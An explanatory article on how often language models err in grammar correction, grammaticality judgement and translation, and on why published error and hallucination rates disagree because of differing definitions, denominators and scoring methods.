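# How often language models err in grammar, translation and mathematics, and why the published rates disagree

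## What does an error rate or a hallucination rate measure?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to correct prose, translate documents, solve mathematical problems and look up facts. The models make mistakes in all of these tasks. Published rates for these mistakes range from under 1% to over 70%, and two rates for what looks like the same task can contradict each other. Some of that disagreement reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from what each rate counts. An error rate is the share of scored units that a grader marks as wrong, and the unit can be an answer, an edit, a sentence or a single claim.

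### How models learn and how benchmarks score them

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit a model to a vast body of text until the probabilities it assigns to the next word resemble those in the text. Nobody labels the sentences true or false at this stage. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain that a model can learn grammar and spelling because they follow regular patterns, whereas a private person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once, in an obituary. They prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a pretrained model's rate of false answers about such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result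 applies to the model before later training, which can lower the rate, partly by getting the model to decline some questions. It still gives a reason to expect fewer errors in grammar than in obscure facts.

The usual test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the model's outputs. An item is a question or a piece of text to work on. The answer key holds the reference answers. If a correct output can be worded in more than one way, a judge (a person or another language model) decides whether the output matches the key.

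*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" counts as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. The judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team chose because its grades agreed with human grades better than those of three other models. Declining to answer, or admitting ignorance, is called abstention, and it causes many of the problems with published rates.

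Graders identify errors differently in each field. In grammar, the grader compares the model's edits with a human editor's, and may also count overcorrections, which are changes to text that was already acceptable. The results are often summarised as an F0.5 score. In translation, a bilingual reader follows a protocol such as MQM or ESA to mark the parts that mistranslate the source or read badly. In mathematics, a program checks the final number or expression against the answer key, or an expert marks the whole argument.

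### Errors and hallucinations

Researchers generally use *hallucination* for false or unsupported content that a model presents as if it were true, so a missing comma is an error but not a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as a special case of errors in the 2025 preprint of *Why language models hallucinate*. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hallucinations from planning errors using the example of a program that operates web pages. The program makes a planning error if it has a correct picture of the page but chooses a poor sequence of clicks, and it hallucinates if it reports clicking a button that does not exist.

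Whether a reply counts as a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asking where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual question answering would not, because it is true. Agreement with a supplied text is called *faithfulness*. A summary can be faithful and still be false, for example if it repeats a wrong date from its source.

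According to Liu and colleagues, the term "hallucination" entered the field in 2019 through work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers studying summaries then applied it to any passage the source did not support, even a true one. As models began answering questions without a source text, the term expanded beyond faithfulness to a source to include false statements about the world.

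Researchers now use "hallucination" in several senses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues reviewed the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences in machine learning and language processing (ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP) between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% count any factually incorrect output as hallucination, however tentative, while 35% define it as a confident error. Another 21% count output that is unfaithful to a given text, and 4% count output that contradicts itself. The reviewers also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, of whom 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty and four reported having done so in their own work.

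Selecting papers by title leaves out studies that measure the same failures under names like "factuality", and selecting by conference leaves out company reports. The percentages therefore describe only one academic literature, but they are enough to show that two hallucination rates can measure different things.

Some definitions are odder than these four. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a hallucination whenever a model answers a question it should have declined. One of its tests has 100 questions with no supporting text, all marked as questions to decline, so even a correct answer from memory counts as a hallucination.

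Liu and colleagues want to bring the competing usages under a single definition, which they first proposed in December 2025. Every study, they argue, already assumes three things, usually without stating them:

- a *reference world*, which fixes what counts as true (a source document, a database, the real world);
- a *view*, meaning the part of that world the model can see;
- a *conflict policy*, which settles which source wins when two disagree.

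Given these, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. In the Holmes case, the two researchers have chosen different reference worlds. Under the proposal, a study would have to disclose its choices, which would help, but Liu and colleagues concede that someone still has to decide how to split a text into claims and which reference to trust.

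Kim and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a hallucination must be confident. They test each wrong answer by asking the question again with different wording, instructions and settings for how the model picks its words. If any version yields the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*. If every answer is wrong and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a *confabulation*. If no version yields the right answer but the model admits uncertainty at least once, they don't count the error as a hallucination.

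That last rule has a large effect. Kim and colleagues applied the scheme to two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the models' failures were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that invited the reply "I don't know" changed those shares to 4% and 32%. The share of failures counted as hallucinations fell from 98% to 68%, although only the follow-up prompts had changed. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a confident false answer to the original question is a hallucination regardless of how the model responds to follow-up prompts.

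Liu and colleagues object to making confidence central to the definition of hallucination. They argue that a web agent that misunderstands a page may say it is unsure, and so avoid a false statement, but still fail at its task. This is a fair point about usefulness, but a weaker argument against using confidence to decide what to count, because the unsure agent has made no false claim and does not hallucinate under their definition either.

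### Four rates from one set of answers

Even if researchers agreed on what a hallucination is, they would still have to choose a denominator. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, answers 700 correctly and 240 wrongly, and declines 60, with no partially correct answers. At least four percentages describe the model's failures, and a paper could report any of them as the error rate or hallucination rate. The table gives these percentages for this hypothetical model and for two OpenAI models from 2025, using results from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post that accompanied the preprint. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined 52%, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and declined 1%.

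| Rate | Calculation in the example | Example | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 240 / 1,000 | 24% | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 240 / 940 | 25.5% | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 240 / 300 | 80% | 33% | 99% |
| Questions without a correct answer, out of all questions | 300 / 1,000 | 30% | 78% | 76% |

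All four are in use. OpenAI's post reports the first as the "error rate (i.e., rate of hallucination)". *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about named entities, subtracts abstentions from the denominator, which gives a version of the second. Jackson and colleagues use the third, and Artificial Analysis keeps it in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition of their benchmark. The fourth is 100% minus accuracy. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade this way, giving an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer.

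The choice of rate can reverse a ranking. By the first three rates, gpt-5-thinking-mini does better than o4-mini, but by the fourth it does slightly worse. A model can also lower the fourth rate by guessing. If the model in the worked example guessed at the 60 questions it declines and got six right, its share of questions without a correct answer would fall from 30% to 29.4%, even though its wrong answers would rise from 240 to 294.

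The third rate can rise as a model improves, because its denominator shrinks. If the same model learns the answers to 50 of the questions it used to decline, it has 750 right, 240 wrong and 10 declined, and its rate rises from 80% to 96% with no more wrong answers than before. A very capable model can therefore have a high hallucination rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Since the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions without a fully correct answer, the model was wrong on about 37% of all questions. That is still a lot, but it is less than half of what a reader would assume if they took the 86% to apply to every question.

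*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, makes the same mistake. It defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those cannot both be shares of one total, because they add up to 142%. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions.

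Declining and answering wrongly are less distinct than they appear in the table. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants that also uses the third denominator, detects refusals by searching for stock phrases, such as statements that the information is insufficient. A reply can contain both such a phrase and a falsehood. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist. Researchers read 64 abstentions from this test by hand and found that in 23 of them the model went on to make specific claims about related concepts. Eleven of those 23, or 17% of the 64, contained something false or invented. The sample is small and the questions are unusual, so the figure does not carry over to ordinary tests, but it shows that a high abstention rate does not rule out false content.

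### From single claims to whole outputs

The worked example treats each answer as one unit. A translated page or a long explanation has many parts, and a grader can count either the faulty parts or the outputs that contain at least one. Liu and colleagues count outputs, since under their definition one false claim is enough for an output to count. *KGHaluBench* reports both, with one rate for whole responses that misdescribe their subject and another for incorrect facts within the responses that pass that first check.

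If an output has n parts, and each part is wrong with probability p independently of the others, all the parts are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each sentence independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, a 50-sentence page has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance of containing at least one, or a little over 39%. One study could therefore report an error rate of 1% per sentence and another 39% per page, and both would be correct. The whole-output rate also depends on length. With the same 1% rate per sentence, it is under 10% for 10 sentences and about 87% for 200.

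The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but often poor. Kim and colleagues describe how models can "snowball", elaborating on an early mistake so that later statements are wrong too. An obscure subject can also cause errors in many sentences of one output while the rest of the test has few. When errors cluster like this, fewer outputs contain an error than if the same number of errors were independent.

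If 100 pages of 50 sentences each contain 50 wrong sentences, the error rate per sentence is 1%. The whole-output rate, which is the share of pages with at least one error, depends on how the errors are spread. It is 50% if no page has more than one error, typically 39% or 40% if the errors fall independently, 10% if they fall five to a page, and 1% if they are all on one page.

Estimating a sentence error rate from a page error rate involves the same uncertainty. If 39% of 50-sentence pages contain an error and errors occur independently across sentences, about 1% of sentences are wrong. If each faulty page instead has five wrong sentences, the sentence error rate is 3.9%.

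## How often do models get grammar wrong?

The figures cited as error rates for grammar come from three different tasks. Nearly all of them measure either how well a model corrects text that a person wrote or how well it judges whether a given sentence is grammatical. Very few measure mistakes in new text that the model writes. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

### Correcting a learner's text

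A correction benchmark usually consists of sentences from learners' essays, each with a version that a human editor has corrected. Software compares the two versions and lists the differences as edits, such as changing "start" to "starts". It lists the model's edits in the same way and counts how many match. Precision (P) is the share of the model's edits that match the editor's, and recall (R) is the share of the editor's edits that the model also makes. F0.5 combines them:

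F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

Suppose the key has 100 edits and a model makes 120, of which 60 match. Precision is 0.50, recall is 0.60, and F0.5 is about 0.52. If precision were 0.60 and recall 0.50, F0.5 would be about 0.58, because the formula gives precision more weight. F0.5 is not an error rate, but precision and recall can each be converted into one. In this example, 50% of the model's edits do not match the key, and the model misses 40% of the key's edits.

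Some of the 60 rejected edits may be good English. If 30 of them are, precision is actually 90/120, or 0.75, and with recall still at 0.60, F0.5 rises to about 0.71. An acceptable edit can differ from the key because the key omits a valid way to repair a real error, which is a fault of the key, or because the edit is an overcorrection.

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) give an example in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*. A learner's sentence about the distractions of a new term contained "the semester start", "can not get away from" and "travelling". The editor changed "start" to "starts" and "away from" to "over". Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also changed "start" to "starts", but it contracted "can not", switched "travelling" to the American spelling and then continued with irrelevant text. The contraction and the American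 spelling are unnecessary but not wrong, and a reader might well prefer the learner's "get away from" to the editor's "get over".

How much a model overcorrects depends heavily on its instructions. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on BEA-2019, a benchmark of English essays with 4,477 test sentences. Their plain instruction was to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, one sentence at a time. A longer one required minimal edits, listed 25 categories of error, gave eight sample corrections and presented several sentences together. Karpo and Chernodub then had Claude Opus 4.6 revise the longer instruction under a researcher's guidance, keeping only changes that raised F0.5 on separate development sentences. The table shows Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, with F0.5 multiplied by 100. Recall in the top and bottom rows is calculated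 from the published precision and F0.5.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Edits the key rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one sentence per request | 53% | 74% | 56.5 | 47% |
| Minimal edits, 15 sentences per request | 74% | 68% | 72.9 | 26% |
| Minimal edits, revised, 15 sentences per request | 82% | 66% | 78.3 | 18% |

Depending on the instruction, the same model on the same sentences has nearly half of its edits rejected or fewer than one in five. By comparison, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had F0.5 scores within about two points of each other on the middle instruction. The best score in the table is within 0.4 points of the score of the best single model trained specifically for this task.

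That closes a gap that was wide for older models. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) told GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it could. It reached 69% recall on the BEA-2019 test but only 52% precision. EditScorer, a small specialised system in their comparison, had 81% precision and 56% recall. Park and colleagues wanted high recall because learners benefit from hearing about more mistakes, and they trained a second model to undo the bad edits.

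Karpo and Chernodub found that presenting sentences in batches, originally a way to save money, also makes models edit fewer of them. As the batch grew from one sentence to 120, the share of development sentences left untouched rose from 34% to 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 44% to 81% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Precision went up and recall went down, so F0.5 barely moved for the three strongest models and peaked at 15 sentences. Karpo and Chernodub conjecture, but did not test, that a longer input spreads a model's attention too thinly for stylistic rewriting.

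A model can also be too cautious. Qwen3-8B almost stopped correcting errors when it received the instruction that Karpo and Chernodub had tuned for Gemini. Its precision of 61% looks respectable, but its recall was 7%.

Goto and colleagues reduce overcorrection without changing the instruction. They have a model correct each sentence eight times, with some randomness, and keep only the edits that recur in enough of the eight versions. The idea is that a missing article has one obvious repair, while stylistic rewrites vary. On BEA-2019, this method raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 55% to 74% and its F0.5 from 56.3 to 68.7, but lowered its recall from 63% to 54%. With Gemma 3 12B, F0.5 rose from 68.5 to 73.3 on Czech but fell from 56.5 to 52.8 on German, where the learners' sentences needed more correction.

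Their results also varied widely with the text. With ordinary decoding, 71% of Gemma 2 9B's edits were wrong according to the key on CWEB-G, a set of web text with few errors. The figure was 42% on BEA-2019 and about 28% on JFLEG, whose editors also rewrote sentences to make them fluent. Part of the difference arises because a model that behaves the same way on every text will have lower precision where there are fewer errors to fix. For example, a model might fix 60% of errors and make 20 needless changes per 100 sentences. If those sentences contain 50 errors, it makes 30 good edits and 20 bad ones, for a precision of 60%. If they contain only 10 errors, it makes 6 good edits and 20 bad ones, for a precision of 23%.

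Text that gets a high F0.5 on a minimal-edit test may not read well. Karpo and Chernodub also measured fluency with an automatic score that uses no reference answers. This score was highest when models corrected one sentence at a time, which was also when they edited most, and it fell almost steadily as batches grew and precision rose. On JFLEG, voting lowered Qwen3-8B's F0.5 from 72.5 to 70.6 but raised its GLEU, which measures overlap with the editors' fluent versions, from 58.9 to 59.8.

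Human readers may well agree with the fluency measures. Goto and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores that need no reference answers agreed with human ratings better than edit matching did, but they add that nobody yet knows how overcorrection affects such scores. Karpo and Chernodub collected no human ratings, so their result shows that two automatic scores disagree and only suggests that F0.5 disagrees with readers.

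### Judging whether a sentence is grammatical

In a judgement test, researchers either ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical or compare the probabilities it assigns to two sentences. The choice between these methods started a dispute in the journal PNAS.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT whether 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, were grammatically correct. They asked each model about each sentence ten times. The models were right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they answered "yes" to 75% of the questions. The newer GPT-3 model answered "yes" 89% of the time, accepting nearly all the grammatical sentences and nearly all the ungrammatical ones. The models also changed their answers when asked the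 same question again. Native speakers were far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences and more consistent.

*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) replied that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows grammar. The researchers instead paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, called a *minimal pair*, and checked which of the two the GPT-3 models gave the higher probability. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability nearly every time, except where clauses were nested inside one another. People had also scored below chance on those sentences, at 47%.

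Hu and colleagues repeated the direct question in the exact wording that people had seen, with one of two letters as the answer. The two GPT-3 models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the human participants. Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key, because it marked sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as wrong when 43% of participants accepted them.

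Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected in *Reply to Hu et al* (2024) that choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one. If probability reflects grammaticality, they argued, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same as the original result. They also found that Hu and colleagues had marked a reply as correct when it merely continued the sentence and ended in the letter C.

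The cut-off test wrongly assumes that a sentence's probability depends mostly on its grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but it is a common kind of slip and almost certainly more probable than a long, correct sentence about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) formalises this by treating a sentence's probability as the product of two hidden causes, its message and its grammaticality. A well-made minimal pair keeps the message roughly constant, so the remaining difference in probability reflects grammar. This is a good defence of minimal pairs, but it also implies that a sentence's probability alone can't show whether it is grammatical. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues the sceptical case, using eight open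 models and a design that includes rare but grammatical sentences.

The same model can have a low or a high error rate, depending on how the test sentences are paired. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 9B on Dutch sentences. The model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 86% of minimal pairs, but in only 63% of pairs that matched a random grammatical sentence with a random ungrammatical one from the same set. Its error rate was therefore 14% on the minimal pairs and 37% on the random pairs.

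They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, using English sentences they damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On the unmatched Dutch sentences, the classifier raised the score from 63% to 73%. The model's activations evidently contain some information about grammar that its probabilities obscure.

Asking models directly has become a better method as they have grown. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared the two methods on 21 open models. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did better when scored by probability, and larger ones did better when asked. The two methods often disagreed about individual sentences, though both were accurate overall. The argument that asking underestimates a model is therefore sound for small models but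 weaker for the larger ones most people use.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had recent models choose the better sentence of each pair, as human judges had done. On 348 English pairs, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each agreed with the majority of human judges on 94% to 95%. A single human judge agreed with the majority of the others on 87%, and a panel of five on 93%. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the models agreed with the majority on 90% to 92%, slightly below the five-person panel.

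These models agree with the benchmark's labels more often than with the majority of human judges. For 19 of the English pairs, or 5.5%, at most half of the roughly 20 judges chose the sentence that the benchmark marks as correct. The three models voting together disagreed with the benchmark's label on 1.7% of all pairs and with the human majority on about 5%. Either figure could be reported as their error rate. Individually, the models identified 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while one human judge identified 47%.

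The models had trouble with local norms in Quebec French. In one pair about a painter's materials, 92% of judges preferred *matériaux* to *médiums*, but none of the seven model-based methods Tang and Qu tried favored it.

Models also still tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a sentence is correct. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports this bias in preliminary tests with single sentences, and so presents sentences in pairs. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that models were close to chance at judging single sentences, and that they missed real errors more often than they raised false alarms. Many of its faulty sentences contain mistakes that native speakers often make, so these mistakes are common in training text and models may learn to accept them. *M-GATE* therefore tests prescriptive rules as much as grammar in the linguist's sense, which helps explain how error rates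 near 50% and near 5% could both be reported in 2026.

Models change grammatical sentences when asked to correct them, but accept ungrammatical ones when asked to judge them. The request probably explains part of this difference, since asking for a correction implies that the sentence contains an error.

Accuracy also depends on the language. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tested 42 models on more than 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages. Each pair consists of a grammatical sentence and a copy in which a verb or participle has been changed so that it no longer agrees with its subject, as in "the boys walks". The table gives the share of pairs in which a model assigned the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability, with languages grouped by how common they are on the web. A *base* model has had only pretraining, and a *chat* model has also been trained to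 follow instructions.

| Languages | Llama 3 70B, base | Gemma 3 27B, base | Gemma 3 27B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Most common 10% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Next 30% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| Least common 60% | 18.9% | 21.7% | 26.9% |

Later training may do less damage than the chat column suggests. It changes word probabilities for reasons unrelated to grammar, so Wang and colleagues left chat models out of their experiments. The evidence for an effect of scarce data is stronger. On 14 of the languages, much smaller models trained on a single language significantly outperformed all the large multilingual ones.

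Agreement is only one part of grammar. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) asked the older GPT-4 to rate sentences in which one question word serves two joined clauses, as in "What did Mary buy and John sell?" GPT-4 was right on 83% of the English sets and 29% of the Norwegian ones. People also make mistakes on such tests, scoring 96% on *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a set of Romanian minimal pairs covering 50 constructions.

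### Writing without mistakes

Someone who uses a model to draft a letter mostly wants to know how often the letter will contain a grammar mistake. Recent counts of such mistakes are hard to find, even for English. Dentella and colleagues, who are critical of the models' linguistic ability, grant that the models' output is largely grammatical but give no figure.

Rare errors are hard to measure because finding them takes a lot of reading. If each sentence a model wrote had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake, an annotator who read 1,000 sentences would have a 37% chance of finding none. Using a model as the annotator would be cheaper but unreliable. A model asked to correct clean text makes many unnecessary edits, as Gemma 2 9B did on web text, so counting its edits would inflate the error rate. A model asked for a yes-or-no verdict might overlook real errors, as in *M-GATE*.

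Human annotation avoids some of these problems. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in models' answers. Two people read each answer independently, two models proposed further errors, and the final dataset included only the errors that all the human validators agreed on. A count under this rule would contain few false alarms, but it would be a lower bound because it would omit every mistake that speakers disagree about.

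For less-resourced languages, researchers often ask people to rate texts instead of counting errors. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), native speakers rate the fluency of 810 generated texts per language from 1 to 5. A 3 means the meaning is clear but the text has some grammatical errors or awkward phrasing, and a 4 means the grammar is correct. The share of texts rated below 4 is close to the share with any grammatical error, although a text can get a 3 for awkward phrasing alone. An average rating is less informative, because a text with one error and a text with six can both get a 3.

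Translation studies come closer to counting models' grammar errors, since their annotators mark the errors in text a model has written in the target language. Minimal pairs also offer indirect evidence, because the probability a model gives a sentence is the probability that the model would write it. If a model gives the wrong verb form the higher probability in a fifth of pairs in rare languages but in about 1% of English pairs, it will presumably make more agreement mistakes when writing in the rare languages.

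Neither the 20% nor the 1% measures how often models make mistakes in prose. Each pair tests only which sentence the model gives the higher probability, so a preference of 51 to 49 counts the same as one of a million to one. A model that narrowly prefers the right form could still write the wrong one almost half the time. Jumelet and colleagues also balanced their selection between easy and hard sentences, including ones like "the keys to the cabinet are", where a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb. Ordinary writing doesn't necessarily have the same mix, and a model writing freely can use constructions it handles well.

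## How often do models mistranslate?

Many of the large counts of errors in models' translations come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators marked an average of 1.2 errors per paragraph in translations from English to Japanese and 4.9 from English to Icelandic. Other figures are much further apart. *HalloMTBench* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 33% to nearly 60%, while *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, finds wrong terms in fewer than one in a thousand samples of game text.

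### How annotators score a translation

The Tencent report gives an example from Chinese sports writing. The original line said that a person named Xia Yuyu had moved countless people, and that 1.4 billion were touched. An older Tencent model, Hy-MT2, translated the name as ordinary words, writing that "the summer rains" had touched people's hearts. It also exaggerated by saying the 1.4 billion were "moved to tears".

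Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a professional translator compares the translation with the source and highlights each error. The translator gives every error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades it as major or minor. The score is the total of the points for these errors, so a higher score is worse. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) gives the standard values as 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error. If the translator grades the misread name as major and the tears as minor, the line scores 6, and a misplaced comma would make it 6.1.

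*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) applied MQM on a large scale to ten of the best entries from WMT 2020, including human translations. The method is slow and expensive, and by 2025 WMT was using it for only two language pairs.

For the rest, WMT25 used ESA (Error Span Annotation), which has no error categories. The annotator highlights each error, grades it as major or minor, and then scores the whole segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The highlighted errors are meant to inform the score, but no formula connects the two. One annotator might give the line about Xia Yuyu 60 and another 30, and a score of 80 does not mean that 20% of the text is wrong.

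WMT26 introduced contrastive ESA, in which annotators judge several translations of the same text at once. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes an automatic scoring system entered at WMT26, notes that how this change affects the results is still unknown.

### Human and machine errors at WMT26

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputes results from the annotations that WMT26 released. Annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and graded 49.1% of them as major. That percentage does not show how many translations contain a major error. The table gives errors per segment for two human entries and one machine entry.

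| Entry | All errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| Machine translation corrected by a person | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| PseudoRef (machine) | 1.58 | 0.55 |

PseudoRef is Kanojia and colleagues' own entry. Seven models translated each document, and software chose one of the results. The three rows do not cover exactly the same text, because human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis. On the 1,363 segments that had both a PseudoRef translation and a human one written from scratch, the PseudoRef translations averaged 78.0 on the ESA scale and the human ones averaged 83.7.

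The choice of model made a bigger difference than that. PseudoRef scored 81.4 where the software had picked a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, about level with the six strongest machine entries. It scored 65.2 where the software had picked one by any of five smaller open models, 14 to 17 points behind the same six entries. Gemini 3.1 Pro's entry scored almost the same on both groups of texts, so the second group was no harder.

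Some of the worst failures were translations into the wrong language. An early version of the selection software, which relied on automatic quality scores, chose translations in the wrong language for 54 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, and 51 of those were in Russian. The software was choosing from many candidates and its scores favored fluent Russian over correct Kazakh, so these figures don't measure how often models confuse the two languages. Kanojia and colleagues added a language check before entering the competition.

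Error counts also varied with the type of text. PseudoRef had 3.16 errors per segment in spoken material, 1.05 in news and 0.57 in software text. Part of this gap may come from segment length, since each spoken document was a single segment while a software document could have up to 37. The spoken documents were automatic transcripts of videos, and annotators judged the translations against the video. If the transcript had a name wrong, a translation that matched it could still count as wrong.

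The ranking depended on the method of averaging because documents had different numbers of segments. Human translation from scratch came first either way. Machine translation corrected by a person came eighth, behind six of the competing systems, when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over segments, but second when they averaged within each document first. The same change moved PseudoRef from thirteenth to twentieth.

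### Difficult texts at WMT25

WMT25 covered 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers added 24 language models and online services. The systems translated between 30 language pairs, and people evaluated the output for about half of those pairs.

The organisers deliberately chose difficult texts. For news, speech and social media, they used a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it, and kept the documents with the worst predicted translations. For speech, this step discarded 90% of the video clips, and a manual check removed about two-thirds of the rest, leaving roughly one in 30. For the human evaluation, the organisers kept only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. This was likely to remove easy passages, which most systems translate in much the same way. Both selections probably raised the error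 counts above what the same systems would produce on ordinary text.

The next table shows results for nine of the languages into which systems translated English. The error columns give averages over all the translations that annotators checked. The other columns give the ESA scores of the top entry in each language.

| Into | Minor errors per segment | Major errors per segment | Literary | Speech | Social | News | Average score |
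|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.0 | 0.2 | 98.4 | 86.3 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 91.4 |
| Ukrainian | 0.8 | 0.3 | 95.2 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 90.9 |
| Chinese | 1.6 | 0.4 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 92.4 | 87.7 | 90.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.3 | 0.4 | 88.4 | 80.8 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 82.0 |
| Italian | 1.4 | 0.6 | 87.0 | 71.9 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 82.1 |
| Estonian | 2.7 | 1.1 | 96.8 | 71.0 | 88.9 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
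| Icelandic | 3.2 | 1.7 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 2.0 | 98.8 | 88.3 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| Maasai | 0.2 | 1.2 | 17.5 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 11.5 |

The average segment had about 95 words in English news and about 145 in speech. An average of 1.2 errors is fairly low for passages that long, especially as most of the errors in Japanese were minor.

Some of the top entries were human translations. Kocmi and colleagues report that the human translation into Icelandic beat the best machine system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 20 points. The 87.5 in the table must be the human score, because if it were Gemini's, the human translation would have scored above the maximum of 100. Gemini must therefore have scored about 67. The human translation into Japanese also ranked alone at the top, so the 91.4 is presumably a human score too.

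A language can have a high average error count even when its best system does well, because the average includes weak systems that few people would choose for that language. Translations into Bhojpuri averaged 2.0 major errors per segment, more than in any other language here, but the top entry scored 94.5.

Literary text received the highest scores in most languages, partly because the organisers had too few stories to select the difficult ones. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the scores are also high because a translation can lose the author's voice without containing anything an annotator would mark as an error.

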